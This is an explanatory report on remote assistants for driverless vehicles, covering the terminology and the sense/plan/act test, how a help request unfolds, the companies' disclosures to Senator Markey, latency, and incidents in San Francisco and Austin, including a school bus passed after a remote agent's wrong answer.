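# Remote assistants for automated vehicles: stepping into an unfamiliar scene while serving many vehicles

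## What a remote assistant does, and how this differs from driving from a distance

A remote assistant helps an automated vehicle from a distance while the vehicle continues to steer, brake and accelerate by itself. The assistant usually sits in a control room, sees the street through the vehicle's cameras, and answers a question or approves a manoeuvre. Companies that run driverless taxis and lorries employ remote assistants because the software still cannot resolve some scenes alone.

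An unusual road closure is a typical situation in which a driverless vehicle needs a remote assistant. Suppose a driverless taxi turns into a street where a water main has burst. Two cones and a repair van block its lane, there is no diversion sign, and a worker in a yellow jacket is waving at something on the far side. The taxi stops and sends a request containing pictures of the scene and a question or proposed manoeuvre. A remote assistant several hundred miles away opens the connection, looks at the scene and replies. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of a situation in which one of Aurora's driverless lorries benefits from human judgement. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the cars of Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, still encounter situations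 they are not prepared for.

Engineers use several terms to describe the event in that street. The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives the taxi. ISO (2022), the international standards body, requires an ADS to be capable of the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis, which excludes lane-keeping aids and emergency brakes. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres such as lane changes, and using lights or the horn to warn other people. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the makers designed the ADS. It includes an ordinary city street but may not include a detour through the oncoming lane at a worker's signal. A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that the vehicle enters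 when it cannot or should not continue the trip.

The taxi can reach that stopped state by itself. Interiano writes that under Aurora's safety requirements, if no assistant answers, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. Ordinarily, the vehicle needs a person to get going again.

### Assistance, driving and monitoring

Most of this vocabulary comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard best known for its scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard's two definitions of remote work. In remote assistance, which is event-driven, a person at a distance provides "information or advice to an ADS-equipped vehicle in driverless operation", so that the trip can continue when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation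 it cannot manage. In remote driving, the person performs in real time part or all of the dynamic driving task, or the fallback when the ADS fails, including braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear.

"Event-driven" in the first definition means that an assistant acts because something has happened and stops when the matter is settled. The vocabulary for automated vehicles from BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes the dynamic driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. Under this definition, an assistant who sees a child run towards the taxi therefore has no duty to stop the taxi, because the ADS is responsible for that.

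Shi and colleagues take their definition of remote monitoring from a 2022 survey by Bogdoll and co-workers, who use the term for observing and assessing the data a vehicle sends about its surroundings, its position or its own state. Shi and colleagues don't treat monitoring as a separate form of remote operation. They argue that a person can only monitor well with a defined objective, something to detect or react to, so monitoring belongs to whichever task it serves. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems* instead lists monitoring, assistance and driving as three functions. When a company says "we monitor our fleet", readers therefore can't tell what the person watching can do.

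The terminology is not settled. SAE avoids the word "teleoperation" because the literature uses it inconsistently, as Shi and colleagues note. Some writers use it only for remote driving, while others also include advice. SAE's definition allows a remote driver to sit inside the vehicle, away from the driver's seat and its controls, but several later documents require the remote driver to be outside. At the United Nations body that writes vehicle regulations, a working group reached no consensus on how to define "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", according to a guidance draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to replace that passage with a statement that the two terms were never meant to differ, since both cover support for an ADS that continues to perform the entire dynamic driving task.

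### The stage at which the vehicle uses the answer

Definitions based on "advice" and "control" become hard to apply when an operator has many on-screen tools. Shi and colleagues, from German research institutes, universities and industry, propose a test based on what happens inside the vehicle, regardless of which tools the operator has.

The software of an ADS can be divided into three stages, called "sense", "plan" and "act". At the sense stage, it takes in data from cameras and other sensors, locates the vehicle, identifies the objects around it and predicts where they will move. At the plan stage, it chooses a behaviour, such as waiting or overtaking, then computes a collision-free path and a speed for each part of that path. At the act stage, a controller follows the path by sending commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Under this division, an operator is giving remote assistance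 if the vehicle processes their input only at the sense or plan stage, and is driving if the input goes to the controller or the actuators at the act stage.

In the burst water main example, telling the vehicle "The dark patch on the road is water, not a hole" corrects what it has sensed, and "Pass the van on the left" contributes to its plan. In both cases the ADS still has to compute the movement and can refuse it. A command to turn the front wheels by ten degrees goes directly to the act stage, so under the test, whoever sends it has taken over the dynamic driving task.

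Whether a remote operator is assisting or driving depends on how the vehicle uses her input, not on the equipment at her desk. Shi and colleagues imagine a vehicle that has detected something ahead which it cannot interpret, perhaps a shadow or a road marking that it has wrongly classed as an obstacle. The operator has a steering wheel and pedals, and she either steers around the object or continues straight over it. The software uses her movements only to determine whether the object is an obstacle, and the vehicle then drives itself on that basis. She is assisting, because her steering wheel never turns the car's wheels. A remote driver may also use the same input devices as an assistant. For example, a mouse would be a driving control if its clicks operated the brakes directly.

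Where the human's input enters the software is a better test than most of the alternatives. It distinguishes an assistant from a remote driver and also determines who is performing the driving task at a given moment. The trigger does not distinguish them, because either may step in at the vehicle's request or after noticing a problem themselves. However, auditors and regulators cannot apply the test just by observing the control room. They need to know the software architecture, which companies seldom publish.

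Much can depend on a remote assistant's answer, even though the role is called "assistance". Shi and colleagues consider an assistant who tells the ADS that an area is drivable although the ADS has detected an object there. The ADS may then disregard the object, which makes it less able to avoid a collision. They hold that when such advice leads a vehicle outside its operational design domain, the assistant must keep watching until the vehicle is through. If the vehicle stays inside the domain, the assistant may approve the manoeuvre and stop watching.

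### Dropping in on an unfamiliar scene

An intervention is a drop-in when the operator was not following the vehicle before it asked for help. The term does not come from any standard, but it describes the main difficulty of the job. The operator who answers the taxi did not see it turn into the street, does not know what the repair van was doing a minute earlier, and may never have seen this junction. The same screens may have shown a different vehicle's video shortly before.

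A driver in the seat knows more about the scene than a remote assistant does. A Level 3 system drives by itself under certain conditions and prompts the person behind the wheel to take over when it reaches its limits. That person may have been reading, but she has felt the car slow down, knows what town she is in and what the weather is like, and can turn her head. However, the car is moving, and she must start driving it within seconds. A remote assistant has no memory of the trip to draw on and must look around to understand the scene, but usually has time to do so. Samuel Wempe explains in a letter for the robotaxi company Motional that requests typically come when the vehicle is standing or moving very slowly. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, writes that Waymo does not design its requests to help with avoiding collisions in real time.

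An air traffic controller also works from a distance, but she has followed the aircraft on her screen since they entered her sector, so she already knows the situation when a pilot asks a question. In a February 2026 letter to the companies, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts compared remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, who likewise stay with a flight from beginning to end. McNamara, a former naval aviator, rejected the comparison because a dispatcher is responsible for monitoring, weather routing and mechanical oversight for the whole journey, whereas Waymo's agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles. He meant this as evidence of how little the cars depend on people, but it also means that the agents start each request without having followed the events that led to it.

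At that moment, the assistant must build situation awareness. Most researchers use the American engineer Mica Endsley's account of it, which distinguishes three levels: perceiving the elements of a scene, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. At the burst main, perception means noticing the cones, the van, the worker and a line of cars facing the taxi in the other lane. Comprehension means realising that the worker is letting the two directions through in turn, and that his wave is meant for the taxi. Projection means anticipating that he will soon release the oncoming cars, and that they will fill the empty lane in ten seconds.

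An assistant can succeed at one level and fail at the next. She may notice every cone but mistake the worker for a passer-by, or understand his role but approve a path that was clear only when she started looking. Not having seen what happened earlier impairs projection most. Someone who had watched the street for two minutes would have seen the worker change the direction of traffic several times, but the assistant has to wait for him to do it again or guess. However, she may have views that a driver in the seat would not, from cameras on all sides of the vehicle, sometimes with the objects that the ADS has detected marked in the picture.

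How often an assistant starts with no knowledge of the scene depends on how the company divides the work. In a pooled service, any free operator takes the next request from the whole fleet. Waymo's software matches each request with an available agent who holds the certificate for that type of question. The agent then returns to what McNamara calls the "work assignment pool" to await another vehicle. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests. Karen Steakley, a policy director at Tesla, writes that they connect to a vehicle only when internal software assigns it to them. Under such a rule, operators cannot look in on a car beforehand, so they start every request without having seen what led to it.

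In assigned supervision, each operator watches and helps a fixed set of vehicles. An operator with five taxis on her screens may have seen one of them slow down at the cones and may know the street from its last trip, so she keeps some of the controller's advantage. But she can look closely at only one taxi at a time, and a call from one she hasn't looked at for several minutes is close to a drop-in. Assigned sets also spread the work unevenly, because two of her vehicles may be waiting while a colleague has nothing to do.

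Actual arrangements can be hard to classify. Christopher Nalevanko, general counsel of Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, says a team monitors the fleet but its members are not "in the loop" until an automated driving system requests input. Zoox can also move sessions from one centre to another when the load rises. This resembles a pool of assistants with someone monitoring the whole fleet, but Nalevanko does not mention whether individual staff are assigned particular vehicles to watch.

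### What seven American companies have disclosed

In his letter of 3 February, Markey asked seven companies 14 questions. They replied between 17 February and 26 March, and the table summarises their answers. Job titles differ, but the work is recognisably the same. Zoox employs "TeleGuidance tacticians", and Motional says it has no remote assistance operators but describes "Remote Vehicle Assistance" agents.

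| Company | What the assistant may do | Remote driving | Where the staff sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information or advice when a lorry asks | No | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Approve choices that the vehicle proposes, or suggest others | No | Ann Arbor, Michigan |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path; in limited cases direct it to move or stop | No | Las Vegas, Nevada |
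| Nuro | Give limited, structured input in unusual or ambiguous situations | No | United States |
| Tesla | Give advice; change path, waypoint or destination; nudge the car forwards or backwards; lock doors; reboot systems | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph | Austin, Texas; Palo Alto, California |
| Waymo | Answer questions, check the cabin, suggest paths | No, by the company's account; a 2 mph tool exists for clearing a traffic lane | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines |
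| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No | Several centres in the United States |

Tesla is the exception in allowing remote driving. Steakley writes that an operator may take direct control only after all other available actions have failed and only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and that the system then limits the speed to 10 mph. This lets the operator move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a company employee to reach it. It counts as remote driving under Shi and colleagues' criterion, no matter how brief or slow it is.

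Waymo's tool is harder to classify. It is for a car that has stopped partly in the traffic lane of a fast road. A specially trained agent could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. McNamara reports that nobody had used the tool outside training, and he maintains that Waymo has no remote drivers. The description does not make clear whether the prompt goes to the planning software, which could still reject it, or straight to the controller. This is also unclear for Tesla's "nudge".

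All of these descriptions come from the companies themselves, which were writing to a critical senator, and there is little outside confirmation. Waymo had the certification firm TÜV SÜD audit its programme in 2025, partly to check whether the work met an industry definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving, and McNamara reports that the audit confirmed it did. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office that followed the letters, Motional's vehicles typically still run with a supervisor on board, so the company's remote staff are not the only people who can help.

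Waymo also gave the most concrete staffing figure. Its *Advice, not control* (2026), published on the day of its reply, says that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The 70 include the specialists who deal with collisions and emergency services, so fewer are free for ordinary requests. Both numbers date from February, when Waymo served six American cities. By September it was operating in 15, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo’s driverless ride-share cars to start offering services in Singapore in 2028*, so the ratio may have changed.

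Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies how often remote sessions occur, per mile or per trip, and in what proportion of them the human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. These figures would be the most informative about the assistants' work, but his office found that none of the companies disclosed how often its assistants intervene. May Mobility argued that such figures are proprietary, change quickly and would mislead because there is no common standard for counting them. Waymo called them trade secrets. McNamara added that the raw number of requests is "not material" to judging the ADS, since the ADS resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent has replied.

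That argument has some force against a bare count of requests, but much less against the second half of Markey's question, which covered only sessions in which a person changed the plan. The trends that companies offered instead do not supply either figure. Waymo states that requests per mile have fallen materially, but gives no number. Motional states that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 per cent now. That share could have fallen because the cars have learned to pass obstacles, which is Motional's explanation, or because other kinds of request have multiplied. Motional gives no total, so readers cannot tell which.

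Markey's office regards the missing rates as a measure of how autonomous the vehicles really are. But Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argued in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls may be a concern for a company's economics but not for safety, and that the dangerous vehicle is the one that fails to detect that it needs help and drives on. He is right that a low rate could reflect either competence or misplaced confidence. But he assumes that the person who takes the call has time to understand the scene, which depends partly on how many other vehicles are calling.

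## One request from start to finish

Most sessions with a remote assistant follow a similar sequence, from when the vehicle requests help to when the operator releases it. For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) asked nine people with at least a year's experience of remote operation to reconstruct this process, because they knew of no published account of it. Each expert imagined being responsible for a fleet of automated vehicles, one of which needed help. They then placed the vehicle's and operator's actions on a template that ran from self-driving to remote operation and back. Five described remote driving and four described remote assistance.

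This sequence combines the four accounts of remote assistance. The vehicle notifies the operator and carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, the movement that brings it to a minimal risk condition. The operator reads the notification, connects, assesses the scene, plans a path and confirms it. The vehicle follows the path while the operator monitors it. The vehicle then checks whether it has rejoined its original course, resumes normal self-driving and disconnects.

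All four experts included the notification and three included the minimal risk manoeuvre, but only one included monitoring the vehicle after it resumed driving itself. The sequence therefore combines differing accounts from a very small group, and it describes one form of help, in which the operator sets a series of points for the vehicle to follow. It is still a useful list of steps, and the seven companies' letters to Senator Markey show where their practice differs from it.

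### What prompts a request

Requests usually begin with a scene that is ambiguous to the ADS. Wempe's example is a Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls at a passenger pick-up or drop-off point. At May Mobility, the trigger is the vehicle's planned behaviour. Nicole DuPuis, its policy lead, writes that agents approve or suggest driving choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour.

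McNamara writes that Waymo's cars may request more context as an extra safeguard, even when the ADS can confidently proceed. For example, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The number of requests therefore depends partly on what the software can do and partly on how much caution the company builds into it.

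Some requests have nothing to do with driving. Waymo's agents check whether a car is occupied or clean, and Tesla's passengers can ask for help and talk to an operator. According to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, when a passenger falls asleep, remote staff speak through the car's loudspeakers and look through the cabin cameras, and company protocols often require them to call emergency services if the passenger doesn't respond. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there.

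The mix of requests changes as the software improves. In the only measure of such a change in the seven letters, obstacles' share of Motional's remote interactions fell from about 90 to about 6 per cent. The software may have learned to handle the easy cases and left the difficult ones to people, so the figures do not show that the assistants' work has become easier.

An example with assumed numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that in 2022 a company received 100 requests a day, of which 90 concerned obstacles and took 20 seconds each, while the other 10 took 90 seconds each. The average request took 27 seconds. Suppose the cars then learned to pass almost every obstacle, so that obstacles made up only 6 per cent of requests, while the other 10 requests a day continued as before. The company would receive less than one obstacle request a day, and the average request would take about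 86 seconds, about three times as long as before, even though the total work would fall from 45 minutes a day to about 15.

The opposite is also possible, since obstacles may have been the harder cases. But new kinds of request are likely to keep appearing as companies expand into new cities, as The Star describes happening at Waymo.

### While the vehicle waits

Companies differ in what the vehicle does after it requests help. A Motional car comes to a safe stop and sends its agent a description of the situation with a proposed plan, which is close to the experts' sequence. A Waymo car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for a reply, and usually resolves the situation before one arrives. In those cases, an agent may be studying a scene that the car no longer needs help with.

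The vehicle also sends the information the operator will work from. Nalevanko writes that Zoox's staff can see and hear what the ADS does, and can see what it intends to do next. Motional's agents have access to the exterior cameras and sensors but not to cameras or sound inside the cabin, so they could not check on a sleeping passenger. Wolf and Diermeyer interviewed four experts on remote assistance, who all rated the camera video as necessary from the start of the handover.

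Software then assigns the request to an operator, either from a common pool or by some other rule. Tesla operators must pass a hardware-based identity check before connecting to any vehicle. At Aurora, session recording starts when the specialist opens the assistance software, and the company links the recording to the specialist's user identity. If a Waymo agent logs out for a break, the system automatically reassigns the agent's tasks.

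The operator starts to understand the scene only after these steps. Motional measures how long its agents take to connect and how long they take to resolve a request. Waymo measures handling time and correctness, but neither company publishes the results.

### Kinds of answer, from a yes to a drawn path

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares a request to phoning a friend. The remote assistant's reply can be a single word or a detailed route, and a more detailed reply leaves less for the vehicle to decide. The burst water main from the previous section can illustrate this range.

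The least directive answer is a yes or no about an object. The taxi sends a query about whether the dark patch ahead is water, and the operator confirms that it is. The taxi still determines whether to move, which way to go and how fast.

Approving a proposed plan goes further. The taxi proposes passing the repair van on the left, and the operator accepts or rejects the plan. Approval settles the choice of manoeuvre, but the taxi still decides when to start, what exact line to follow and whether to go at all. DuPuis writes that May Mobility's system must validate every suggestion and may reject, adjust or delay it if conditions on the road require it.

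When an operator marks a lane as closed, the taxi must choose among its remaining options, which may include waiting, using another lane or taking a different street. Choosing a lane for the taxi is more directive because it leaves only one option. Motional's agents, for example, may ask a car to make two successive lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. The car still has to find a gap in traffic for each change and control its own speed and steering.

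Drawing a path is the most directive form of advice. The operator places a series of points on the street, and the taxi turns them into a drivable line. The taxi still controls its speed and distance from other road users, and it can stop partway or refuse to start.

Some companies also allow short commands that are harder to place on this scale, such as Tesla's nudge or a Motional agent's instruction to move or stop at an emergency scene.

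Answering yes to a question about an obstacle may need as much care as drawing a path, even though a drawn path is more directive. The vehicle can still detect an obstacle in a drawn path and refuse to follow it, whereas a wrong answer about the obstacle may lead the vehicle to disregard it, the risk that Shi and colleagues identified.

### The vehicle's own check, and the end of the session

All seven companies claim that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. McNamara describes the most detailed example, a video in which a Waymo car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the assistant proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does so. One session can therefore include several answers from the assistant, and the vehicle checks each one against what its sensors detect at the time.

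This kind of check works best against physical conflicts. It is less reliable when the advice concerns a traffic rule or the meaning of someone's signal, because the road may look clear when the vehicle should wait. In January 2026, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin after a remote assistant wrongly told the car it could, according to a preliminary federal finding reported by The Texas Tribune (2026).

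Once the vehicle accepts an answer, it carries out the manoeuvre and the operator may watch. The experts' sequence includes this monitoring, and one of them added that the operator should be able to intervene if the return to self-driving goes wrong. Waymo's interactions appear to be shorter. McNamara writes that one typically lasts only seconds before the agent is free to help another car. But if the first car has trouble again a few metres on, the next agent may have to start from the beginning.

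The session leaves a record the company can use later. May Mobility logs each proposal and creates a ticket for review, and Motional turns human-reviewed plans into training data for its software. If that training succeeds, the same scene should not produce the same request again.

### How an answer goes out of date

The street continues to change while a request travels to the operator and an answer travels back. Latency, the network's part of this delay, is short. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected one-way figures from five companies in 2026:

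| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case reported |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds from American centres, 250 from abroad (medians) | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not given |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the operator, 80 back to the vehicle | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 milliseconds |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst-case latency. The office sees the spread as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold, and it criticises Waymo in particular for the longer delay to its staff in the Philippines. McNamara replies that the route through the network matters much more than physical distance, since Waymo's American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency.

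The overseas centres add about a tenth of a second each way, but how much that matters depends on the task. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. Delay affects every correction a remote driver makes while steering, whereas a remote assistant answers only occasionally and normally needs much longer to decide on an answer than the network needs to transmit it. At Waymo, the average time from request to advice, including transmission and the agent's work, is "a matter of seconds".

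The following timeline uses the burst main example again. All its numbers are assumptions, including the one-way latency of 0.25 seconds. At the start, the worker is holding back the oncoming cars, and the lane beside the repair van is empty.

| Seconds after the request | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi asks whether it may pass the van |
| 0.25 | The request reaches the control centre |
| 5.25 | An operator connects and begins to look around |
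| 14.25 | She looks at the oncoming lane for the last time, in a picture that the camera took at 14 seconds |
| 16 | The worker releases the oncoming cars while she is studying another camera view |
| 20.25 | She approves the manoeuvre |
| 20.5 | Her approval reaches the taxi |
| 22.5 | The taxi completes its check and is due to move |

When the taxi is due to move, the operator's information about the oncoming lane is 8.5 seconds old. The network accounts for half a second of this, and the rest comes from her work and the taxi's processing. Doubling the latency to May Mobility's worst case of 500 milliseconds would make the information 9 seconds old. A faster network would help very little, but she would have seen the change if she had checked the oncoming lane again just before approving.

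In this example, the taxi should detect the approaching cars and stay where it is. Nalevanko relies on this protection when he writes that a Zoox robotaxi would not act on guidance based on stale information if it conflicted with reality. Suppose instead that the worker releases the cars at 24 seconds. The lane is still empty when the taxi checks it, so the taxi pulls out and meets the cars beside the van. It can brake, but it now blocks the only open lane. The approval was out of date because the worker was about to change the direction of traffic, and the taxi's sensors could not detect that as they could an object in the road.

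An expiry time on approvals offers partial protection. DuPuis lists controls against executing expired commands among May Mobility's cybersecurity measures but does not give the time limit. If the taxi had been set to reject any approval based on a picture more than five seconds old, it would have rejected this one and prompted the operator to look again. That would have lengthened the session for little benefit, because the cones were unattended and expiry times matter most where people and traffic are moving.

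### When no answer comes or the link fails

An ADS needs a default action for when nobody replies. Aurora's lorries, for example, may leave the freeway. The default is less obvious for a robotaxi waiting at a junction, because staying put may protect its passengers but obstruct everyone else.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation were concentrated in a short period. Waymo acknowledges that this created a backlog and that delayed responses in some cases added to congestion. Allison Drutchas, a lawyer for the company, later told a federal safety forum that Waymo had learned it needs to identify places or times in which "the car should sort of trust its opinion and proceed" without a response (Axios, *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*, 2026). The car would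 then treat the junction as a four-way stop and yield to other traffic.

This changes the default from waiting to proceeding, which is reasonable when the ADS could have answered the question itself but would not be safe when it could not. The company must therefore separate the two kinds of question in advance, and a vehicle that is wrongly confident may misclassify its question.

A failed connection creates a similar problem, except that adding operators cannot solve it. Motional's cars perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if they lose the link during a session. Waymo's can keep driving to find a suitable place to pull over, and its agents must escalate a case if the delay becomes significant. If one of its centres has an outage, Waymo moves the work to another, but that does not help a car with no signal.

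The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that these plans assume the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without guidance. The objection is fair when the request arose because the vehicle could not find a way out. Even a successful stop may leave the vehicle in a bad place. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco power cut also took down cellular networks, and warned that hundreds of immobile robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo's explanation focuses on the backlog, so the event does not show how its whole fleet would behave without a connection. In a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, a legal scholar calls for emergency plans that cover lost communications together with overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews.

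### When advice is not enough

If an ordinary assistant cannot resolve the situation, the case may go to someone with more training or to someone who can reach the vehicle. Motional leaves the car in its minimal risk condition and may send nearby field staff. Waymo's Event Response Team in the United States, made up of its most senior assistants, deals with collisions, speaks to police and passengers, and arranges towing. Tesla uses low-speed remote driving as a last resort before sending someone.

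Public employees sometimes provide the help on the scene. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* describes how a Waymo car got stuck trying to get around stopped traffic during a fire near Redwood City, California, in August 2025. Remote assistants could not free it, and a Waymo employee wanted the officers there to drive it away and arrange transport for its passenger. Waymo has its own roadside assistance team, but TechCrunch identified at least six emergencies in which first responders had to take control of Waymo cars and move them.

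People in the street also need to be able to reach the company, and quick responses to the vehicle's own requests don't help them do that. At a hearing covered by Futurism, a city emergency official testified that police had to help move Waymo cars at four or more junctions during the San Francisco power cut. One member of her staff called Waymo and spent nearly an hour on hold.

### The Austin shooting of March 2026

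Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in Austin's nightlife district. The first emergency call came at 1.58 am. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, medical commander Roger Patterson told a city hearing covered by The Austin Chronicle. The car had been picking up a passenger nearby and had stopped sideways while attempting a U-turn.

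Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* uses a bystander's video to reconstruct what followed. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the recording and scanned a code on the side of the car to contact Waymo's specialists. About 30 seconds later, he got into the front seat. He then took nearly a minute, while communicating with Waymo, to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes, but the ambulance had already taken another route.

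City officials maintain that the blockage did not significantly affect patient care or the overall response. The size of the response may have helped. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, the medical service's chief told reporters that more than 20 of its resources attended. The same three-minute blockage could have mattered much more if there had been only one ambulance and no other street to use.

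The officer's escalation worked largely as planned. The officer used Waymo's procedure for first responders, and the remote staff answered. But it depended on an officer being free to move a car during a mass shooting. It also began with the officer's call, and neither Axios nor The Austin Chronicle establishes whether the car had already requested help. Having assistants wait for requests can fail if the vehicle does not detect how urgently it needs to move.

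Remote assistance worked better a few streets away. Minutes after the first blockage, firefighters found four or five Waymo cars backed up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances lining up behind them. Firefighters and police tried unsuccessfully to wave the cars on for several minutes, through several changes of the traffic light. The cars moved after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistants.

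Waymo should also have routed its cars away from the area. Austin expects companies to close off a zone of roughly 1,000 feet around a major emergency, but Patterson testified that Waymo's zone that night was significantly smaller, and city staff said it did not take effect quickly. An earlier closure could have kept some of the cars from reaching streets where they needed a person to get them out.

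## Answering the vehicle's question or approving its plan

A remote assistant who approves a manoeuvre makes her own judgement. The software requests approval either because it could not classify something or because its makers wanted a second opinion before it went ahead. A plan that looks sensible on her screen may rest on the same mistake that led to the request.

### What the operator has to judge

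In the burst water main example, passing the repair van on the left would take the taxi into the oncoming lane, so the operator has to decide whether the manoeuvre is lawful. That depends on the worker in the yellow jacket, who may wave traffic through against the usual rule or hold it back when the road is clear. Recognising an object is only part of knowing what the law requires. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a stop sign on a school bus or in a crossing guard's hand means something different from one on a post.

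She also has to judge whether there is room. The taxi can usually measure the gap beside the van better than she can estimate it from video, but she should check the space beyond the van. If cars are queuing there, the taxi won't be able to return to its own lane and will end up facing oncoming traffic.

Other people may act before the taxi has finished. The worker may release the oncoming cars, or an impatient driver behind the taxi may pull out at the same moment. The van could also be hiding a second worker or an open trench. The cameras can't see behind it, so looking longer at the same view won't help the assistant, and she should not assume the road is clear just because she sees nothing on it.

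Finally, the vehicle may have sent the wrong question. "May I pass on the left?" treats the van as an obstacle to get around. If the worker's wave means "wait", the taxi needs information about the worker that a yes or no about the van would not convey. The operator needs another way to reply, such as marking the lane as temporarily closed.

When the vehicle asks about a fact, she has less to check, but she also sees less of what her answer will lead to. Suppose the taxi asks only whether the dark patch on the road is water. She correctly answers yes, and the taxi drives on past a worker who was holding up his hand, a manoeuvre she had no chance to object to.

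### What a yes-or-no prompt leaves out

A narrow prompt directs the operator's attention to one part of the scene, so if she is asked whether a patch is water, she can answer without noticing a worker elsewhere. She has also just started viewing the scene and may not know a worker is there. None of the seven companies that replied to Senator Markey reported testing how a prompt's wording affects the answers. The concern therefore rests on reasoning about the task, without measurements of how often narrow prompts cause mistakes.

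Operators can read narrow prompts quickly and are likely to agree on the answers, which a reviewer can later check for accuracy. A broader question, such as "Is it safe to go?", would require the operator to look over the whole scene, and two careful operators might disagree. It would also come close to asking the operator to decide how to drive, which the ADS is supposed to do. Asking for one missing fact leaves that decision to the ADS, but it works only if the ADS has every other fact it needs.

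A single question can also combine several. If a vehicle asks whether an object is a parked van with its hazard lights on, "no" could mean that the object is not a van, that the van is not parked or that its lights are off. Each may call for different behaviour, but the vehicle receives the same reply. A prompt with a separate answer for each possibility would remove the ambiguity but take slightly longer to read.

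### The Austin school bus case

The most detailed public account of a wrong answer is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It covers an incident in Austin, Texas, at about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026.

A westbound school bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two driver's-side stop arms extended. The road has two through-lanes in each direction, an eastbound turning lane and no central divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. An unoccupied Waymo car approached in the left eastbound through-lane and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

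Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it did the same. There was no collision. Texas law requires drivers approaching a stopped school bus that is displaying its stop signals to stop and remain stopped.

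The ADS had therefore responded correctly at first, and the car set off only after it received a person's answer. The agent was asked whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals, not whether the car could go. The NTSB has not described how the software then decided to drive. Because the prompt combined two questions, "no" would have been correct if either the vehicle was not a school bus or its signals were inactive. It was a school bus with active signals that morning, but the one-word reply does not show which part the agent rejected.

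It is also not known why the agent gave that reply. The preliminary report does not describe the pictures the agent saw, how long the agent looked at them, or whether the prompt allowed an answer such as "cannot tell". Three cars had just driven between the Waymo car and the bus, and the report does not mention whether any vehicle blocked the camera's view. The agent may also have seen other drivers passing the bus and inferred that its signals were off, or may have misread the prompt. Any of these explanations would fit the sequence of events, and no evidence yet favors one. Koopman cautioned against anticipating the investigators' analysis of the root cause.

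The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent held an American driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed the advice. The agent's location makes a foreign licence less likely, since Waymo's foreign-licensed agents work in the Philippines, although the NTSB does not mention the agent's licence. A network delay is also a weak explanation, because the stop arms were still extended when the car drove past, and a picture from a fraction of a second earlier should have shown them too. The most important question is why the car followed the advice, because all the companies rely on the car to reject an agent's mistaken advice.

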